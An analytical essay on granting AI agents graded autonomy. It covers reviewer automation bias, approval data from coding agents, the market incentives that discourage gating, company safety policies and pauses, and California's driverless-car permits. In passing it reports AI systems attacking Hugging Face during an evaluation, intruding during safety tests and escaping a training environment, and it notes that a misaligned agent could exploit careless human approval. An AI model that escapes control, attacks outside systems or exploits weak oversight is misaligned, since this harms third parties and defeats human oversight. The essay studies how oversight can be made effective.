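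One answer is for the airline to keep using a tested model for as long as the supplier offers it, though it would forgo some improvements and might miss security fixes. Another is to agree in advance which tests a new model must pass, as in a predetermined change control plan, so that certification does not have to start from nothing at each renewal. The airline can run the 1,000 past claims it set aside through a new model in a day or two, but it has to wait for live claims to arrive. An airline that gets 400 illness claims every three months would need almost two years to receive 3,000, and by then it might have changed models eight times.

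The airline can avoid some of this work by keeping the parts that change separate from the rest. If it replaces the language model, its evidence about how the agent reads insurance terms is out of date. But the program that blocks refunds above $200 is ordinary code, so the airline's tests of that limit remain valid as long as the new model can pay people only through that program.

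## Whether human approval at the lower levels protects anyone

At L4 and below, gating schemes rely on a person as well as programmed limits to stop the agent's mistakes, so they accept weaker evidence about the agent. The US health research agency AHRQ cautions that such arrangements assume people review AI output effectively and consistently, which is not always true. A programmed limit, such as a block on refunds above $200, applies to every refund, even on a busy night.

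Some arithmetic shows what the assumption requires. Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct proposals that she rejects by mistake. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, her approval helps only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the errors she removes, and the right side is the errors she adds. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and she catches 30% of its errors, she must wrongly reject fewer than about one in 330 correct proposals. The condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves, because fewer errors are left to catch.

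### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An employee who approves an invalid refund because the agent proposed it makes an error of commission. If she overlooks an earlier refund for the same flight because the agent never mentioned it, she makes an error of omission.

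*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

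Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

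Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a more mixed result. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them reconsider. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 65% of the time. They kept it in only 35% of cases (8 of 23) when they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, and in 92% when no source seemed to support it. A refund agent that quotes a clause of the insurance policy with each proposal might likewise make employees more likely to accept its proposals, whether good or bad.

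Reviewers can do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the researchers attributed harm to a pathologist adopting its mistake in only 12 of those. Perhaps these specialists could easily check the AI's suggestion against the slide in front of them. An employee reviewing the agent's summary of a claim has less to check it against.

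### What users of agents approve

Coding agents provide the best data on approval in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

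The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that this kind of supervision catches dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Steering the work this way is useful, but a person can do it well and still miss a command that deletes the wrong database.

Independent surveys also find that many approvals are careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types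 of action.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of practitioners asked about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Neither survey used a representative sample, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

Before making Claude Code's automated check the default, Anthropic tested whether human reviewers would catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked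 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People might be more careful with their own files. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous request, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who click quickly. Even so, the test resembles an approver's job more closely than the medical studies do, because the dangerous request was a rare exception among routine ones.

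People outside the software industry did better in a shorter test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these unrequested actions. They may have allowed some of the others deliberately, since 88% of this group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% also let the assistant read private messages.

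### Formal and effective autonomy

An agent's formal autonomy is the level its owner has set. Its effective autonomy depends on what the person approving its actions checks. If an employee approves every refund without checking it, the agent is formally at L4 but effectively at L5, because the approval step only delays each payment.

Settings can hide the same gap. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of the rules covered a whole programming language. An agent that may run any Python program can do almost anything, even in a mode that normally asks for permission. Conversely, a user who turns off approvals may still watch the agent closely.

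An autonomy certificate would not reveal this, because it certifies only that an agent asks for approval, not that anyone reads the request. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" and ask how developers could stop a misaligned agent from exploiting it to gain more autonomy.

The rule *m* ≥ *r*(*h*, *a*) should therefore use the effective level for *a*. The step from L3 to L4 is larger than it appears, because at L4 the employee can approve without reading. Unless the airline has measured how many errors she catches, it should require nearly as much evidence for L4 as for L5.

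Weber and Taneja recognize that poor review also distorts the evidence used at the next gate. Suppose 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the employee catches 30% of the errors. She rejects 0.3% of proposals, so the agent's error rate appears to be less than a third of what it is. If she tires and catches only 5% of the errors, the rejection rate falls to 0.05%, and the agent looks even more ready for promotion.

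### Five hundred requests a day

Suppose the refund agent handles 500 requests a day and gets five of them, or 1%, wrong. An employee spends a minute reviewing each decision and catches 30% of the errors. On average, she stops 1.5 errors a day and misses 3.5, or almost 1,300 a year.

The airline could instead send her only the requests that would require it to pay more than $200 or give up a seat it could not get back. Suppose there are 50 of these, and errors are as common among them as among the rest. She could spend ten minutes on each in the same working day. Assume that an error costs $1,000 in this group and $50 otherwise.

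| Design | Requests reviewed | Share of errors caught in review | Errors that get through per day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | None | 5 | $725 |
| Review everything | 500 | 30% | 3.5 | $508 |
| Review large or irreversible requests, no more carefully | 50 | 30% | 4.85 | $575 |
| Review large or irreversible requests closely | 50 | 90% | 4.55 | $275 |

Selective review lets more errors through in both versions, but most of them cost little. It loses less money than reviewing everything only if the employee catches more than about 44% of the errors she sees. The case for it therefore depends on whether people pay closer attention when they have fewer, more important decisions.

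### Fewer requests, better decisions

There is some evidence that people examine what they are asked to approve. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject a plan as a matter of taste, but they still have to read it first.

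In Yan's experiment, by contrast, seeing fewer requests did not lead people to reject more overreaching actions. One group let an AI model handle the routine actions and saw ten requests instead of 18, yet it approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it was asked about. The task took only about two minutes, though, so nobody had time to tire. Fewer requests may help more over a full working day.

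The content of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a user asked to approve running a setup script cannot see from the request what the script will do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. For a large refund, the airline's software should show the employee the booking and the full insurance terms, so she does not depend on the passages the agent quotes.

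She could also decide the claim before seeing the agent's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. With ten minutes per request, she has time to do this, and the agent is then effectively at L2 for those claims.

If the airline reviews requests by risk, it needs one gate for the small ones, which now run at L5, and a stricter gate for the rest. Ordinary code should sort the requests, because an agent that judges the importance of its own actions could misjudge one and skip review.

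Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. The surveys support its doubts about requiring approval for every action. But a person cannot intervene in time to stop a payment that takes a second, so a rule for agents would still have to require approval before some actions.

### Audits and planted errors

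For the 450 small requests, the airline could check a sample afterwards, as Utah's acne pilot does in its last stage. If an employee decides 20 of them afresh each day, she will find about six errors in a 30-day month when the agent is wrong 1% of the time, and about 30 if the rate rises to 5%. The audit would reveal such a rise, but it comes too late to prevent the errors it finds, so it suits actions whose worst result the airline can accept. It also requires records, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit what their agents do.

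Weber and Taneja recommend testing the reviewer with planted errors. The airline could mix two invalid claims into the employee's work each day and make sure that no money is paid out if she approves them. If she catches 12 of the 40 planted over 20 working days, her estimated catch rate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 18% to 45%. The airline can then correct its other figures, since a rejection rate of 0.3% and a catch rate of 30% imply that about 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong.

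The test works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Anthropic's were clearly dangerous, so reviewers would probably miss subtler mistakes more often. Employees who know about the test may read more carefully, which is a benefit as long as the testing continues. The airline could make the result a condition of L4, for example by requiring the reviewer to catch 70% of planted errors each month. If she falls short, it should reduce her workload or move the agent to L2 or L3, where she has a larger part in the decision.

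The airline could use the same errors to test an automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of clearly dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check alone missed one in nine, so an airline that relied on it would also need a fixed spending limit.

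### When people make results worse

A reviewer can also reject good proposals. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed every action blocked about 6% of the actions the user's own request required. A reviewer who behaved like them would stop three of the refund agent's five daily errors and reject about 29 of its 495 correct proposals.

Medical trials raise a similar concern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two later trials in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians using it still did not clearly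 beat the AI alone. The figures from Chanda and colleagues fit this pattern. Their system was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, which is somewhat higher than the accuracy of the physicians who used it, measured across the whole study.

According to an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Feng and colleagues accept that involving users can make an agent's work worse when the information is too complex for them to follow.

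These trials mostly used written cases in which somebody had already collected the facts. With a real patient or customer, a reviewer may notice something missing from the record. Average scores also give every mistake equal weight, but a reviewer may be worth having to catch the one refund in a hundred that is large enough to do serious damage.

The airline can find out which applies to its own claims during the shadow stage by having auditors settle the disputed claims, then comparing the agent's error rate with the employees'. It would also have to show some employees the agent's answers to see how the two perform together. If the agent makes fewer and less expensive errors on small refunds alone than with an approver, the airline should skip L4 for those refunds and put its gate between L3 and L5.

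## Why market incentives resist gating

An airline that builds its own refund agent has good reason to gate it, because every invalid refund costs the airline money. If the airline instead buys the agent from a software company, the seller decides how long to test it before release and which autonomy level to recommend. The seller pays for the tests and loses sales while they run, but most of the benefit goes to airlines and their passengers. The seller therefore has several incentives to release the agent early, with more autonomy than the evidence supports.

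### What a seller gains by skipping the gate

Much of the harm from a faulty agent falls on people who neither built nor bought it. Suppose $2 million of testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but the seller would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. The testing is worthwhile for society, but the seller would spend $2 million to save $500,000.

AI companies' own tests harmed outsiders in July 2026. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recounts how an OpenAI evaluation turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests. OpenAI then spent heavily on containing its models, so it bore some of the cost, but only after the attack.

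Buyers could encourage gating by paying more for reliable agents, but they usually cannot tell which agents are reliable. Suppose an airline is choosing between two agents, one that pays invalid refunds on 1% of claims and one that does so on 3%. On 10,000 claims a year, at $400 per error, the better agent saves the airline $80,000. If the airline cannot tell them apart and thinks either is equally likely to be the better one, it would pay at most $40,000 more for either than for an agent it knew to be the worse one. If the testing behind the better agent costs $60,000 per customer, its seller loses money by testing. Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars.

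A short trial does not solve the problem, because over 50 claims the worse agent has a 22% chance of making no mistakes and the better one has a 39% chance of making at least one.

Sellers could publish their test results, but few do. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, February 2025) found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. In the next edition, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of 30 products. Nearly all the agents ran on models from three families, so a seller can point to the model maker's safety tests instead. Those tests do not show how the model behaves with the seller's instructions and tools.

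Autonomy is also much of what the seller offers. Suppose an employee takes five minutes to handle a refund request and one minute to approve an agent's decision. With 500 requests a day, approval at L4 cuts the daily work from 42 hours to about eight. Moving to L5 saves those eight hours too, worth about $91,000 a year at $30 an hour. A seller that recommends L4 until better evidence arrives has to persuade the airline to forgo that saving while a rival promises it immediately.

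The evidence that market incentives change what companies release is mostly indirect. Anthropic's quick switch to auto mode in Claude Code gave customers fewer interruptions, but the company could also defend the switch on safety grounds by citing its test of human reviewers.

An early seller also gains customers who are slow to leave. An airline that has connected one agent to its booking system and trained its employees to use it would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another. The early seller also learns from live claims where its agent fails, while a competitor that is still testing has only old or invented claims to learn from. Demand can come quickly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra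 was straining its computing capacity.

A seller that waits for good evidence can miss a whole generation of models, as the airline could during its shadow stage. Anthropic (2026) described the same problem with laboratory studies of biological risk when it explained its revised safety policy.

Investors add pressure by comparing rival companies. 刘 cites reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster, with revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. Both companies were also preparing to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

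Spending on safety makes a company look worse in such comparisons in the short run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI did not intend to pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, so it would have to absorb them. The reports do not show that investors asked anyone to skip safety work, and OpenAI announced a pause in training the same week the reports appeared.

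### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how these pressures can lead two companies to skip a gate that both would prefer to keep. Companies A and B each choose whether to gate an agent or ship it early. The profits in the table are illustrative.

| | B gates | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A gates** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| **A ships early** | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

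If B gates, A earns 8 by shipping early and 6 by gating. If B ships early, A earns 4 by shipping early and 2 by gating. A earns 2 more by shipping early whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both ship early and earn 4 each. They would have earned 6 each if both had gated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a company that ships early expects to pay 3 in damages. Shipping earns it 5 instead of 8 when its rival gates, and 1 instead of 4 when its rival ships. Gating earns it 6 and 2 in those cases, so gating is now the better choice in both. Any expected liability above 2 would have this effect.

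A 10% chance of having to pay 30 gives the required expected liability of 3. But a company with assets of only 15 can pay no more than that, so its expected liability is 1.5 and it would still ship early, much like the developer in Ramakrishnan's example.

The table omits harm to outsiders, so it understates what society loses when both companies ship. It also assumes that the companies do better when both gate than when both ship. If early agents attracted many new customers, both companies might earn more by shipping. Neither would then want an agreement to wait, and only outsiders would have a reason to demand a gate.

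The game also happens only once, whereas AI companies release products every few months. Suppose each company gates as long as the other does, but ships early in every later round once the other has cheated. A cheater gains 2 now, by earning 8 instead of 6, and loses 2 in each later round, by earning 4 instead of 6. If profit in the next round is worth *δ* times as much as profit now, cheating does not pay when

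2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which gives *δ* ≥ ½

Companies that expect to compete for years should easily meet this condition. Cooperation can still fail if a company thinks one release could decide the market or cannot tell whether its rival gated. With many competitors, one company that refuses to cooperate can ruin the arrangement for the rest.

Finally, real companies have options between gating an agent and shipping it to everyone. They can release it to a few customers first, which gives them some income and evidence without the full risk. An unreliable agent can also drive customers away, so a company may earn less than 8 by shipping it early. The risk of losing customers restrains sellers most when customers can see the mistakes. An airline using a bad agent may notice long queues within hours but might not notice invalid refunds for months.

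### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies' safety policies are the best evidence of whether companies accept limits that their rivals do not. These policies concern catastrophic risks rather than how well an agent handles routine tasks such as refunds, but a delay costs a company sales whatever the reason.

Anthropic made the strongest early promise. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot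 commit to following alone.

Anthropic's main reason closely follows the game. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

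Besides competition, another reason was that Anthropic found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Some of the strongest protections might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

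The competitive argument has a weakness, because Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment because of pressure that might come later. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw this as a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. A company has less reason to keep its promises if it expects its rivals to abandon theirs.

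Version 3.0 includes narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
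| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the situation that matters most in the game, which is a close competitor with weak protections. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

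OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Such clauses are not always bad for safety. In the repeated game, each company keeps gating because it knows that its rival will stop if it does. Anthropic's second commitment adds a promise to be careful when everyone else is. But the threat works only if companies can observe one another, and a company that wrongly believes its rival has stopped gating may relax its own protections.

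Anthropic's earlier policy also had some success. In May 2025 the company activated stricter protections for some models, including programs that block dangerous requests about weapons, and Anthropic says it did this alone "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and some companies later built similar filters. Anthropic therefore accepted these costs before its rivals did, but they were small enough that it never had to choose between its promise and its business.

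A company can also revise a voluntary policy quickly. By May 26, 2026, three months after version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic had issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The best counterexample to the game is OpenAI's decision to slow down in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and resumed smaller ones to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

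Some burdens continued after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It expects staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. The company also reports "great cost and delays" from moving research into more secure environments.

OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not make the same sacrifice at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier, citing a 186-page risk report, that its protections made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were releasing some models first to selected partners, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic may have needed a pause less than OpenAI did, however, if its protections were as good as it believed.

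The August pause's effect on OpenAI's sales is unclear. 刘 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and thought the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released Astra in September. Some online commentators suspected that the pause was marketing, or a way to explain a disappointing training run, and outsiders had little evidence to test these suspicions.

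OpenAI's own rules seemed to call for a fuller halt than the one it carried out. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level until it had specified adequate protections. By August 18 it had paused many jobs involving Astra but continued others under stricter controls. Because the promise was voluntary, OpenAI itself decided whether these measures were enough.

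OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Company leaders later said it came "at a real competitive cost" but did not give a figure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

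OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, a company that made no progress for 25 days would have agents limited to tasks roughly 13% shorter than they could otherwise have completed. OpenAI continued some work during the pauses, which reduces the loss, but restarting delayed projects may have taken much longer than 25 days.

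These pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that this was impossible without help from regulators. OpenAI paused for a few weeks, under pressure from investors, while a rival continued. But both pauses followed incidents, whereas a gate would hold a company back before anything went wrong. OpenAI also doubted that it could keep acting alone. Siddiqui describes a September meeting at which Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

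### Limits that every company would share

In the game, both companies earn more when both gate, so each has a reason to want an agreement. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed responsibly "for much longer", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to measure progress that companies could share.

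Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies could agree not to go below a certain score until they understood and monitored their models well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. This was a real disadvantage, though probably a small one, and OpenAI accepted it first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's pretraining loss figures, which are the same measure on a different scale, and offered to work on shared measures.

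Between these two posts, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the wider agreement in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The proposal therefore puts no burden on anyone yet, and a company risks little by supporting it.

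Kaplan's objections show how hard it would be to write the agreement. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so loss does not reflect what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal scale of capability:

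| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 is lower | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan argues that companies could raise a model's loss on purpose without making the model weaker. A cap might also push them to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

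A separate estimate suggests that the cap would have some effect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the leading ones. If the same were true of the best private models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not be true of them, especially if companies had to look for improvements outside pretraining.

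In the repeated game, each company has to see what the other is doing. It can't if companies can manipulate the measure, because the other could ship early while appearing to keep the agreement. A workable agreement would also need somebody to check the figures.

### Buyers and insurers

Business customers can change suppliers' incentives without any agreement between the suppliers. Large companies commonly refuse to buy software unless the supplier has a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines its security and other controls. Suppliers pay for these audits because they would otherwise lose sales. Their serious competitors have to pay too, so a supplier gains little by refusing.

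The same could happen with evidence about agents. In the illustrative game, a company that ships early while its rival gates earns 8. If customers who account for more than a quarter of that income refused to buy without evidence, the company would earn less than the 6 it could get by gating. If both companies were shipping early, either could switch to gating and win these customers from the other. The customers could be a minority, but they would have to ask for the right evidence. A SOC 2 report may show that a supplier protects the airline's data, but not how often the refund agent misreads a policy.

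It is hard to say how many buyers already demand such evidence. The agents that Staufer and colleagues examined were widely used, although developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only a few of them. Most customers were evidently willing to buy without public evidence. Some may have received test results under confidential contracts, which would protect them but not smaller customers.

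Insurers can exclude the risk or charge for it, with different effects. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that, starting in January 2026, let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An airline with such an exclusion would pay for more of its agent's mistakes itself, so it would have a stronger reason to test the agent or demand evidence from the seller. But an exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies.

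Insurers that base premiums on test results reward gating directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that announced its plans in 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Suppose an insurer charged the refund agent's seller $300,000 a year without test results and $100,000 with them. Testing that cost $150,000 a year would pay for itself, even if no customer asked about it. The seller would take on the cost of testing before its rivals, but it would also pay a lower premium than they did.

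Insurers, like everyone else, struggle to estimate how often agents cause serious harm, because they have few past claims to work from. They may underprice cover to win business, or charge so much that sellers go without it. Unlike most buyers, however, they can demand test results in private and refuse to insure a seller that has none.

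## Who would issue and enforce the grades

An insurer that refuses to cover an agent cannot stop an airline from running it uninsured. Grades can bind everyone only if somebody has the legal power to refuse or revoke them. Driverless cars are the fullest test of that power, because competing companies have put them on public roads in states with very different rules.

### California's three steps

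In California, a manufacturer of self-driving cars must test them with a trained driver at the wheel, then without one, before it may apply to offer them to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for each of these three steps. A robotaxi company must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements before it can charge passengers. The DMV's latest rules don't change that, according to Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

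Those rules date from April 2026 and are effectively a maturity gate. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

The mileage alone is weak evidence that a car is safe. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, estimate that human drivers have roughly three injury crashes per million miles in places like those Waymo serves. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 22% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. By the zero-failure rule, a company would need about a million miles without an injury to show that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock of the research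 organization RAND calculated in 2016 that showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death. The main safeguard is therefore the safety case, and its value depends on how well its reviewers judge it.

The DMV can also restrict a permit without revoking it, by limiting a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. People remain involved even when nobody is in the car. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants, who help a car without driving it, need only a valid driver's license.

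### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 the Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected after recording dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

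Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. It judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting the accident, because officials had not seen the dragging when the company showed them its video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not told the officials what it showed.

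Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines to state and federal authorities, but losing its permits hurt it far more. General Motors (GM) had spent over $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, but by then Cruise had gone more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo gained customers.

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in these results, but a federal rule requires companies to report crashes publicly, so outsiders can check the counts. Serious crashes are rare, so the true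 reduction could be much larger or smaller than 85%.

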